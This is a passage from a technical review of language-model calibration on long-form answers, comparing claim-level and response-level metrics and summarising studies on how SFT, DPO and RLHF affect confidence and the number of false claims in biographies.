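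Question-based scoring depends on good questions, which can be hard to produce. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, so varied replies don't indicate an error. But "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives away the answer. In their tests on atomic claims, the best question-based scores had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.65, while the best scores that compared claims with whole samples had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.79. The claims in Farquhar and colleagues' study were larger and often combined several facts, which probably made them easier to turn into good questions.

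### Claim-level and response-level calibration

Suppose an answer has N claims with confidences p₁ to p_N, and let yᵢ be 1 if claim i is correct and 0 if not. Claim-level calibration means that

$$P(y_i = 1 \mid p_i = \beta) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

over all the claims in all the answers. Response-level calibration gives each answer one confidence, often the average p̄ of its claim confidences, and compares it with the share of correct claims ȳ:

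$$\mathbb{E}[\,\bar{y} \mid \bar{p} = \beta\,] = \beta$$

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* writes both definitions as probabilities, but ȳ is a fraction. The paper's response-level ECE compares the average confidence in each bin with the average ȳ, as the formula with the expectation describes. The Brier score becomes the mean squared difference between p̄ and ȳ.

Averaging over a whole answer can hide large errors in the confidence of individual claims. For example, suppose a model makes twenty claims in an answer. It gives ten of them a confidence of 100%, and six of those are true. It gives the other ten a confidence of 60%, and all ten are true. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 80%, so the response-level gap is zero. But the first ten claims are overconfident by 40 points and the other ten are underconfident by 40 points, for a claim-level ECE of 0.5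 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The AUROC is only 0.19, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A reader who trusted the claims with 100% confidence and doubted the rest would believe all four false claims and doubt ten true ones.

Good claim-level calibration doesn't guarantee good response-level calibration either. Suppose one answer has ten claims at 90% confidence, all true. Another has ten claims at 90%, of which eight are true, and ten at 50%, of which five are true. Across both answers, 18 of the 20 claims at 90% are true, as are 5 of the 10 at 50%, so the claim-level ECE is zero. But on average the first answer is underconfident by 10 points and the second is overconfident by 5. Someone deciding whether to publish a biography needs response-level calibration, while someone editing it needs claim-level calibration to know which claims to look up.

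### Grades and readers instead of claims

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that a single confidence for a long answer is ambiguous. A figure of 80% could mean an 80% chance that the answer is completely correct, or certainty that it is 80% correct. They replace it with a probability for each level of correctness, for example each grade from 0 to 5. A model might give the Lindqvist biography a 70% chance of deserving a 4 and a 30% chance of deserving a 3. It is calibrated if 70% of all the answers with a 70% chance of a 4 do get a 4, and likewise for every other grade and probability. Their score, ECE-M, computes an ECE for each grade s and weights it by how often that grade occurs:

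$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} P(Y = s)\,\text{ECE}(s)$$

They treat correctness as a distribution as well, because graders may disagree about a long answer.

Huang and colleagues get the model's distribution either by having the model grade its own answer several times or by measuring how similar the answer is to fresh samples. The similarity method treats "four-fifths similar to another sample" as "four-fifths correct", which is a strong assumption, since a model can repeat its mistakes. ECE-M also doesn't account for the distance between grades, so Huang and colleagues report the correlation between expected and actual grades alongside it. A grade can cover coherence and completeness as well as facts, which suits essays and summaries, but it doesn't show which claim is doubtful.

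Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a text by what its reader comes to believe. Someone reads a text z and later faces a question x, such as the year of Lindqvist's birth. The reader's forecast f(x, z) gives a probability to each possible answer. A model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if its texts lead the reader to calibrated forecasts. In a version that looks only at the reader's top answer, this means

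$$P\Bigl(Y = \arg\max_y f(x,z)_y \;\Big|\; \max_y f(x,z)_y = \beta\Bigr) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Band and colleagues also define a version of calibration that applies to the probability of each answer separately, and an even stricter one that applies to the whole forecast at once. They care about forecasts because people act on them. If a doctor's forecasts are calibrated in the strictest sense, the doctor can correctly estimate how well any rule for choosing treatments will work on average.

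With this definition, the model's doubt counts only if the text conveys it to the reader. The claim about the Norblad Prize had a support share of 0.10, but the biography states it as flatly as Lindqvist's nationality. A reader who fully believes every unhedged sentence has 100% confidence in each claim, so the ECE is one minus the accuracy, or 0.33 for this biography. Writing "She may have won the Norblad Prize" instead would lower the ECE. The definition doesn't require a list of atomic claims, but the result depends on the questions and on the reader. One person may take "fairly sure" to mean 60% and another 85%, so the same text can be calibrated for one and not the other.

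### What distorts the scores

How finely an answer is split into claims affects every average. Song and colleagues give an example in which SAFE turned one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Easy claims like the first two tend to be true and to have high confidence scores. If a checker added "Mara Lindqvist was a person" and "Mara Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist" to the earlier table, both with a confidence of 1, the ECE would fall from 0.27 to 0.20 even though the biography hadn't changed. Scoring larger units lowers the measured accuracy. Bouchard and colleagues found that 72% of the claims in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash were correct but only 46% of the sentences, because one wrong detail makes the whole sentence count as wrong.

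Unit size also affects discrimination, though not always in the same direction. Bouchard and colleagues got higher AUROCs for claims than for sentences. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) found the reverse in more than 50 models, with better discrimination for whole lines than for single items. Its tasks, such as multiplying matrices, have a single right output that a program can compute, so errors in checking can't explain the result. But a row of numbers differs a lot from a sentence, and the study relied mainly on token probabilities instead of repeated samples, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Unit size affected calibration less than it affected discrimination in the study's tests.

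The claims in an answer also depend on each other. If a model confuses Lindqvist with another chemist, it will probably get her birthplace, university and prize wrong together. In Amit and colleagues' tasks, when 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, they edited the models' partial answers in a DNA task, where each letter has a fixed partner regardless of the letters before it. Corrupting earlier letters made the next letter more likely to be wrong. A test with 500 biographies of 25 claims each therefore provides much less information than 12,500 independent questions would, and error margins that treat the claims as independent will be too narrow. Pooling also gives long answers more weight, so a biography with 60 claims counts three times as much as one with 20.

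Pooled AUROCs can mislead for a related reason. Models are likely to be both more confident and more often right about famous people than about obscure ones, which raises the AUROC even if their confidence scores don't help find the errors in any particular biography. When Amit and colleagues compared items only within the same answer, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7.

Most checkers count a claim without support as wrong, so missing evidence makes models look overconfident, as strict grading does for short answers. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, 55% were supported, only 3% were contradicted, and the results for the other 42% were inconclusive. VeriScore labels both the contradicted and the inconclusive claims "unsupported". If the search finds no evidence for a fifth of a model's true claims, a model that is perfectly calibrated at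 90% confidence will look overconfident by 18 points. Missing evidence may also make the support share look like a better measure of confidence than it is. A minor detail is less likely to recur in fresh samples and less likely to be on Wikipedia, so a true detail can get both low confidence and an "unsupported" label, which looks like good discrimination.

Finally, a model can score well by saying less. FActScore leaves out the biographies that a model declines to write, and doesn't penalize short ones. If the model had written only "Mara Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist", its precision would rise from 67% to 100%, but its F1@8 would fall from 0.57 to 0.40 because F1@8 rewards coverage. *HalluLens* (2025) reports the same pattern in real models. On LongFact, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. These F1 scores depend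 heavily on K, and GPT-4 Turbo's drops to 66.4% when K is 178.

ECE does not measure how much an answer covers. The one-sentence biography would have an ECE of zero, because both of its claims are true and have a confidence of 1. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside a FActScore, and comparisons of base and tuned models on ECE need the same two figures. Otherwise, a tuned model could appear better calibrated just because it leaves out the details it is most likely to get wrong.

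## Does preference tuning harm calibration on short open questions?

Tuned models are usually more overconfident than their base models on short open questions, as they are on multiple-choice tests. Researchers find this both when they sample many answers to a question and when they read the token probabilities of a single answer. But some of the most striking numbers make the harm look larger than it is, because the open questions in these tests are often harder than the multiple-choice ones. It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from preference tuning itself, since different studies point to different stages of training.

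### Repeated answers from base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma models that had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. (They write "Gemini" in the main text but "Gemma" in their list of models.) Two of the four question sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, were factual, and SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The other two were mathematical. GSM8K contains school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level problems.

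They asked for answers in three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. Every prompt included five solved examples in the requested style, and the tuned models also got explicit instructions about the format. They measured sampling confidence from 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1.

Their error measure is a smoothed version of ECE. Ordinary ECE groups answers into bins by confidence, so answers at 0.699 and 0.701 may fall into different bins. The smoothed version compares each answer with others of similar confidence and gives closer ones more weight. With the amount of smoothing they chose, it behaves much like ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

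Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy. Good calibration is difficult on a hard test like SimpleQA, because a model that gets few answers right can be calibrated only if its 50 samples scatter over many different answers.

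Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident. On TriviaQA and SimpleQA, Nakkiran and colleagues found no response style in which the models were mostly underconfident. Less accurate tuned models tended to have larger calibration errors, but mainly because a model that makes more mistakes can be more overconfident. Apart from this effect, more capable models were hardly better calibrated than weaker ones.

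Their appendix gives scores for individual models. This table has the smoothed ECE of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Model | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, phrase | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

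The scores around 0.95 seem implausibly bad. A model gets one only if it repeats the same answer to a question almost every time and is right on at most about 5% of the questions. Nakkiran and colleagues mention that Qwen models sometimes started reasoning when told to give only the answer, so they dropped answer-only replies to the maths questions that ran past 15 characters before the first line break. The remaining replies may often have been fragments instead of real answers. The sentence scores, at about 0.5, are probably a better guide, although reasoning first could have affected those too. Both sets of scores are far worse than the base models' errors of 0.02 or 0.03 on direct answers.

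On the same problems, the tuned model Ministral 8B Instruct had calibration errors of 0.017 and 0.020 in two of the three styles, as low as those of a good base model. So tuning doesn't have to harm the calibration of sampling confidence, though it often does. Ministral's base version isn't public, so the two can't be compared directly.

Good calibration in base models also has limits. Nakkiran and colleagues expect different results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A base model that has picked up a misconception from its training text would be overconfident even before preference tuning.

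### Why reasoning can make a model underconfident

Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On GSM8K, this happened because sampling confidence is measured for the most common answer, which was almost always right even when many of the samples were wrong. An error in one line of working can change the final number, and different samples contain different errors.

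Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but on OpenMathInstruct-2 they were overconfident, while the base models with reasoning were underconfident. The size of the error in the table can therefore be misleading. For Qwen3 8B with reasoning, it falls from 0.203 in the base model to 0.126 in the tuned one. But if each model's error lies entirely on one side, confidence minus accuracy went from about −0.20 to +0.13, a shift of about 33 percentage points towards overconfidence.

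So the same effect that tuning has elsewhere could improve calibration wherever the base model starts out underconfident. This matters for current chat models, many of which reason before they answer. However, the study didn't test reasoning on TriviaQA or SimpleQA, and its maths results may not carry over to factual questions, because recalling a date gives a model fewer chances to make a random slip than a long calculation does.

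### Scoring the same answer with two models

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, measured token confidence instead. They tested the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B on MMLU and on four sets of open questions: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (queries typed into Google), WebQuestions (also based on web searches) and SQuAD (questions written about Wikipedia paragraphs). The prompts asked for brief answers and included five examples. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, graded the open answers. In a check of 100 answers, it disagreed with a human on only one.

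Confidence was the plain average of the answer's token probabilities. In calibration plots for TriviaQA, the tuned model was worse calibrated than the base model in all three model families. This agrees with the sampling results, even though the two studies measured confidence very differently.

Tan and colleagues then had the base model score the tuned model's answers. They fed it the same question and the same answer, and read off the probability it gave to each token:

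$$c_b(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_b(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the tuned model's answer, T is the answer's length in tokens, and P_b denotes the base model's probabilities. The base model only scores the tuned model's answer. For example, the tuned model might wrongly answer "Sydney" with a confidence of 0.9, while the base model gives that word a confidence of 0.4. Rescoring leaves accuracy unchanged, so any difference in ECE must come from the confidences.

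This makes it possible to correct a tempting misreading of the results. The tuned Llama model has an ECE of 0.107 on MMLU, 0.173 on TriviaQA and 0.453 on Natural Questions. Going by those figures alone, tuning seems to do about four times as much damage on Natural Questions as on multiple choice. But they describe only the tuned model, and a harder test can raise the ECE of any overconfident model. In the table, each cell gives the ECE with the tuned model's own confidence, the ECE with the base model's confidence in the same answers, and the difference. (The differences come from unrounded scores.)

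| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.107 / 0.038 / 0.070 | 0.257 / 0.039 / 0.218 | 0.247 / 0.047 / 0.200 |
| TriviaQA | 0.173 / 0.031 / 0.142 | 0.341 / 0.112 / 0.229 | 0.212 / 0.027 / 0.185 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 / 0.246 / 0.207 | 0.556 / 0.316 / 0.240 | 0.440 / 0.230 / 0.210 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 / 0.187 / 0.196 | 0.449 / 0.198 / 0.250 | 0.364 / 0.159 / 0.205 |
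| SQuAD | 0.526 / 0.296 / 0.230 | 0.601 / 0.322 / 0.280 | 0.446 / 0.213 / 0.233 |

In all 15 comparisons, calibration error is higher with the tuned model's own confidence than with the base model's confidence in the same answers. If both models are overconfident throughout, the difference in error equals how much more confident the tuned model is. On Natural Questions, for example, the tuned Llama model's confidence in its answers is about 21 points higher than its base model's.

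### Is the loss larger than on multiple choice?

For Llama, the answer appears to be yes. The difference between the two scores is 0.070 on MMLU, twice that on TriviaQA and three times that on Natural Questions. But Qwen and Olmo don't follow this pattern. Qwen's difference is 0.218 on MMLU and averages 0.250 on the open questions. Olmo's is 0.200 on MMLU and averages 0.208 on the open questions, and it is slightly smaller on TriviaQA than on MMLU.

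The base model's confidence scores also account for much of the increase in ECE between tests. From MMLU to Natural Questions, ECE rises by 0.346 with the tuned Llama model's own confidence and by 0.209, or 60% as much, with its base model's confidence. For Qwen and Olmo, the increase with the base model's confidence is over 90% as large, so tuning adds roughly the same amount of error on both tests. Nearly all of the increase for those two models arises because the Natural Questions items are harder or because the measure works worse on them.

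Llama stands out mostly because its calibration on MMLU is unusually good. On open questions, its average difference is 0.194, close to Olmo's, so the two are about equally overconfident relative to their base models. A developer who checked only multiple choice could therefore wrongly conclude that preference tuning had done little harm to Llama's calibration.

The loss also has less room to grow on MMLU. Tuning can add at most 30 points of confidence to an answer that the base model gives 70%, but it can add 60 points to one that starts at 40%. Qwen may be near this limit. If it errs only towards overconfidence, an ECE of 0.257 means that its accuracy on MMLU can't be above 74%. If its accuracy is close to that, its calibration error could hardly have been larger. A somewhat bigger difference on open questions is therefore weak evidence that tuning acts more strongly there.

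The base model's ECE of 0.246 on Natural Questions is also hard to reconcile with the finding that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly. One difference is that the base model here judges answers it didn't write. A tuned model may prefer answers or wordings that the base model would rarely choose, but that should usually lower the base model's confidence and so reduce overconfidence.

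Averaging token probabilities has the opposite effect, because easily predicted tokens, such as an author's surname after the first name, raise the average. This can't happen on MMLU, where each answer is a single letter. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, because TriviaQA is also full of names and the Llama and Olmo base models still score about 0.03 there.

Problems with the tests may inflate the measured errors. The search queries in Natural Questions are several years old, so outdated reference answers may make models look more overconfident than they are. SQuAD questions come with a paragraph that contains the answer, but the prompt that Tan and colleagues publish has no place for it. Without the paragraph, a question such as "When did the second phase begin?" may not have an identifiable answer. The very high errors on SQuAD, up to 0.601, are therefore weak evidence of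 how well calibrated chat models are on the ordinary questions people ask them.

TriviaQA is the most informative of the four because its questions make sense on their own and two of the three base models look well calibrated on it. Tuning adds 14 to 23 points of calibration error on TriviaQA, compared with 7 to 22 on MMLU. So the loss of calibration carries over in full to short free answers and is larger for some models, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that it is several times larger.

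The harm to calibration from tuning is smaller in larger models, but it doesn't disappear. Tan and colleagues tested four sizes of tuned Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA. ECE fell from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.269 at 14 billion, 0.266 at 32 billion and 0.209 at 72 billion. When calculated with the base models' confidence instead, it fell from 0.112 at 7 billion to 0.044 at 72 billion. The gap shrank from 0.229 to 0.165, probably partly because larger models get more questions right and so have less room to be overconfident.

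### Which stage of training does the damage?

Most of these comparisons, like the multiple-choice ones, are between a base model and a finished chat model, so they can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Isolating it requires testing the model just before and just after that step.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with two versions from the Zephyr project, one with SFT only and one with SFT followed by DPO. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO model was much worse. This is the most direct evidence that preference tuning harms calibration on free-form answers. It also fits their theory, which predicts calibration only for models trained by next-token prediction, as in pre-training and SFT. But the comparison covers only one small model and one DPO recipe, so it can't show how often preference tuning has this effect.

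An older study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* started from LLaMA 7B, the first version of Llama, and found that instruction tuning caused the loss while RLHF added little. It tested the models on three tasks:

- predicting a randomly chosen token in a passage of ordinary text;
- predicting the first token of a name or other entity in a passage from Wikipedia;
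- answering MMLU questions with a letter.

The Wikipedia task comes closest to a short factual answer, since the first token of a name often determines the rest. But the model did not write a complete answer to an open question in any of the three tasks, and confidence was always the probability of one token.

For SFT, the study used two datasets cut to the same size. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 starting tasks, while OpenAssistant contains conversations written by thousands of volunteers. Training all of the model's weights on Alpaca harmed calibration most, and in almost every setup calibration got worse as training went on. OpenAssistant did less harm, and after one pass through it the model was even better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, although this didn't last. The study's explanation is that Alpaca's answers are less diverse.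 An analysis of the two datasets did find Alpaca's answers more similar in meaning, but the study didn't vary diversity while holding everything else fixed, so the explanation remains a guess.

The training method also mattered. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, extra passes through the data often changed ECE by only about 0.001, while full training made it visibly worse.

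The finding about RLHF is weaker because the study used LoRA for that step to save computing power. LoRA had done little damage during SFT, so RLHF with LoRA might be expected to have a small effect whatever RLHF does in general. The RLHF run also started from a model that was already badly calibrated after three passes of Alpaca and may have had less calibration left to lose. The preferences came from GPT-4's rankings of answers by three language models, not from people. The result shows that a light round of PPO need not make an overconfident model worse, but it is weak evidence about what full preference tuning does to a modern model.

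Tan and colleagues more recently tested Olmo 2, whose developers released a version from each training stage. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards answers that an automatic check finds correct, so it doesn't use preferences. Using the base model's confidence for the final model's answers gave an ECE of 0.027. With that as a rough starting point, SFT accounts for about 73% of the total increase, DPO for 18% and RLVR for 9%.

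These shares are only approximate. The starting point comes from the final model's answers, and if accuracy changed between stages, ECE could have changed without any change in confidence. The order of the stages also matters, since the first stage to raise confidence leaves less room for later stages to raise it further. Even so, the results support the older study on the main point. SFT caused most of the harm to the calibration of token confidence in Olmo 2, and the later stages added to it.

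*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, found that SFT gave better-calibrated confidence than RLVR on decision-making tasks. Both methods improved accuracy, RLVR more so, but RLVR left models highly overconfident. The study measured confidence from the token that states the decision, which is closer to multiple choice than to free text. Its results suggest that the kind of reinforcement learning matters, but it didn't test preference tuning.

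The results may disagree because they measure confidence differently. The Zephyr result uses sampling confidence, which ignores wording, while the Olmo 2 result uses token confidence, which depends on it. SFT teaches a model to word its answers consistently, and that can raise token probabilities even if the total probability of each answer stays the same. Suppose a base model gives Canberra a total probability of 0.6, split equally between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". After SFT it might use only the first wording, so the probability of that reply doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while the sampling confidence stays at 0.6. However, the prompts in both studies included five examples of how to word answers, so SFT probably had little variation in wording to remove. The training data could matter just as much, since Zephyr's SFT may have changed the model less than Olmo's did.

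Nakkiran and colleagues wrote in the November 2025 version of their paper that "RL instruction-tuning" breaks calibration, but in their ICLR 2026 abstract they wrote that "instruction-tuning procedures" do. The second wording is broader and fits the evidence better, since DPO isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense and most of the tuned models they tested had been through several kinds of training.

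The obvious next test is to measure sampling confidence at every stage of Olmo 2, comparing how often each model's most common answer comes up with how often that answer is correct. This would show whether DPO affects Olmo 2 as it did Zephyr. Tan and colleagues drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.5, but they calculated semantic entropy and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. By that measure, ECE fell from 0.258 after SFT to 0.197 after DPO and 0.191 after RLVR, the reverse of the trend in token confidence. A rescaled entropy isn't a probability of being right, so its ECE depends partly on the rescaling method.

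## Does the harm extend to biographies and other long answers?

Chat models are poorly calibrated on the individual claims in biographies and other long answers, but how much of this is due to preference tuning is much less clear. The calibration studies tested only finished chat models, and the studies that varied the training counted false claims without measuring confidence. The training studies suggest that ordinary preference tuning can add many false claims to a biography, largely by making it longer, but that developers can also use preference tuning to remove them.

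### How miscalibrated are chat models in long text?

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, posted in October 2024 and published in 2025, has the most detailed results. It tested seven instruct models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models wrote biographies of 500 people, answered the LongFact prompts, and described subjects from WildHallu, a set of 7,917 topics from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. The researchers compared 30 samples of GPT-4o's work with their own and put its error rate at 6.4%.

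The table shows claim-level ECE for the smallest model in each family. "Support share" is the share of 20 fresh answers that agree with a claim.

| Source of confidence | Llama 3 8B, biographies | Llama 3 8B, LongFact | Llama 3 8B, WildHallu | Mistral 7B, biographies | Qwen2 7B, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support share, omissions count as doubt | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.111 | 0.137 | 0.109 |
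| Support share, omissions ignored | 0.374 | 0.126 | 0.219 | 0.422 | 0.417 |
| P(true), claim shown alone | 0.326 | 0.143 | 0.192 | 0.302 | 0.293 |
| P(true), claim shown with its topic | 0.355 | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.248 | 0.265 |
| Self-rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0.445 | 0.415 |

For Llama 3 8B on biographies, ECE ranges from 0.10 to 0.37 depending only on how confidence is measured. The lowest figures come from counting omissions as doubt, which lowers confidence in every claim that some samples leave out. This reduces ECE when a model is wrong about half the time, so the low figures are weak evidence of good calibration. On biographies, only 47.5% of Llama's claims were right, 40.3% of Mistral's and 50.2% of Qwen2's. The other four measures show large errors. Qwen2's self-ratings give an ECE of 0.415, close to the roughly 0.50 it would have had if it had been certain of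 every claim.

ECE is far lower on LongFact than on biographies for most measures, mainly because the models made fewer mistakes there. When omissions are ignored, Llama's ECE and Brier score on LongFact are both about 0.13, as they would be if the model were nearly always certain and about 87% of its claims were right. Its self-ratings look well calibrated on LongFact, with an ECE of 0.035 against 0.268 on biographies, but they were no better at picking out errors, with a slightly lower AUROC of 0.67 against 0.71.

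Larger models' ratings of their own claims were much better calibrated. From the smallest to the largest model, the ECE of self-ratings on biographies fell from 0.415 to 0.114 for Qwen2 and from 0.268 to 0.106 for Llama 3. The ECE of the support share hardly changed in either family, so whether calibration appears to improve with size depends on the measure used.

Scoring whole answers also hides much of the miscalibration. For Mistral 7B on biographies, P(true) with the topic shown had an ECE of 0.248 when each claim was scored separately, but only 0.083 when the study averaged the claims in each biography.

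Somewhat newer models don't look much better. Bouchard and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 4 models and rarely found a claim-level ECE below 0.1. The models got between 65% and 79% of the claims in their biographies right. Their confidence scores were still useful for ranking claims. Dropping the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Token confidence was less dependable. Averaged over a whole biography, its correlation with accuracy was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for either Gemini model.

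### Does confidence change along the text?

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also divided each answer's claims into five equal groups by position and averaged the confidence in each group. When the models judged their own claims, confidence fell steadily through the answer. The support share was lowest in the middle. The paper's explanation is that the middle contains specific details, which vary between samples.

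The fall in self-judged confidence is easier to interpret as doubt than the dip in support share is, but it could be either good or bad for calibration. In Amit and colleagues' tests, early errors led to later ones, which gives some reason to expect later claims to be less accurate. If they are, confidence should fall. But the five-part analysis covers confidence and not accuracy, so it can't show whether confidence fell too little, too much or about the right amount. According to the study, earlier work with token probabilities found that models instead grew more confident as they wrote.

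Confidence can stay well calibrated when answers are long, depending on how it is measured. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 answers to science and maths questions from up to 20 models. Average answer length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set to 2,403 on a set of expert-level questions. They took ten answers to each prompt and measured confidence by how often the final answers agreed. This measure was well calibrated in chat and reasoning models, whereas P(true) and stated percentages clustered near the top of the scale and had almost no relation to accuracy.

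There are two reasons for caution about that result. First, one of the study's main summary figures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if the model's accuracy were always 20 points below its confidence. Second, each answer leads to a single result that a program can check, so a long calculation is closer to a short answer with working attached than to a biography with 40 separate claims.

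None of these studies tests a base model on long answers, so they can show that chat models are miscalibrated in long text, but not whether the models were better calibrated before tuning.

### How does tuning change the number of false claims?

The best evidence on the effect of training comes from *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which compared biographies written by a model at each stage. The researchers started with Llama 2 70B. For SFT, they used 3,200 instructions with answers written by people. For DPO, the model graded its own answers on how well they followed instructions, and training favored the answers with higher grades. Each version wrote biographies of 183 people, which the researchers scored with an automatic version of FActScore.

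| Version of Llama 2 70B | Right claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Average share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with five example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Meta's own Llama 2 Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |
| After SFT and DPO adapted for factuality | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

SFT doubled the number of wrong claims in the biographies, and DPO added another 31%. Both steps also added correct claims, but these made up only about 30% of the net increase. SFT added a net 5.8 correct claims and 13.3 wrong ones, and DPO added 3.5 correct and 8.2 wrong. The shorter biographies seem to have already included most of the facts the models could get right, with guesses filling the extra space.

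Comparing the base model with the SFT model isn't entirely fair, because only the base model saw example biographies, which may have kept its answers short. Comparing the SFT and DPO models is fairer because both got the same plain request. The DPO model made more false claims, but the share of claims that were correct fell only slightly, from 44.7% to 42.3%.

On other kinds of question, DPO didn't consistently lower accuracy. For 241 factual requests from a general test of instruction following, the share of correct claims rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, even though wrong claims rose from 29.0 to 34.6 per answer. On a third set, the share of correct claims fell from 54.4% to 52.9%. Answers got longer on all three sets, by 22% for biographies and by more than 60% on the other two. With this recipe, preference tuning increased the number of errors mainly by making answers longer.

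Training a model to prefer more accurate biographies can make its own biographies less accurate. In a pilot with Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues gave the model retrieved documents, which raised the share of correct claims in its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer these biographies over the ones it had written unaided. Without documents, the resulting model got only 23.5% of its claims right. It had learned to write the kind of detail that the documents supplied, without learning the facts. When they ranked the model's unaided biographies by accuracy and trained on those pairs, the share rose from the original 39.1% to 41.6%.

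### Can preference tuning reduce errors?

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) based their method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* on that kind of ranking. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people, scored them with FActScore, and paired them, with the more accurate biography in each pair as the preferred answer. They then used DPO on these pairs to train a version of Llama 2 7B and tested it on 125 people who weren't in the training set. It made 19.3 right claims and 2.8 wrong ones per biography, while Llama 2 Chat of the same size made 21.4 right claims and 6.3 wrong ones. Its error rate was 12.0%, about half of Llama 2 Chat's 22.6%. On medical questions, the error rate fell from 38.1% to 19.1%.

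The same training helped Llama 2 Chat less, lowering its error rate on biographies only to 17.9%. Still, these results show that preference tuning doesn't have to make long answers less accurate. The training used DPO, the same algorithm that added false claims in *FLAME*. The results differed because the training favored different answers.

The two papers report opposite results for ordinary chat training. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, Llama 2 Chat was more accurate than a model with SFT only (77.4% versus 68.7%). In *FLAME*, the chat model was much less accurate than the SFT model (33.2% versus 44.7%). Model size can't easily explain this, because the larger chat model had the lower score. The choice of people and the wording of the request probably matter more. Tian and colleagues chose well-known people and asked for a single paragraph, and the 7B chat model made about 28 claims.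 Lin and colleagues asked for "a bio" of people who varied in fame, and the 70B chat model made 67. The SFT baselines also differ, since one was trained on text written by an earlier Llama model and the other on answers written by people. Any claim about how RLHF affects the accuracy of biographies therefore needs to specify who the biographies are about and how long they are.

Another version of Tian and colleagues' method bears more directly on calibration. They turned each claim into a question instead of looking it up, had the base model Llama 1 7B answer the question 20 times, and used its sampling confidence as the claim's score. Training Llama 1 to prefer biographies with high average scores raised the share of right claims from 69.6% to 81.9%. The share rose because the model wrote less, with right claims falling from 13.5 to 9.7 and wrong ones from 6.5 to 2.4. This could only work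 if the base model's sampling confidence carried information about which claims in its long answers were true. The result shows that the confidence is useful for ranking claims, but not that claims with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

### Invented details about little-known people

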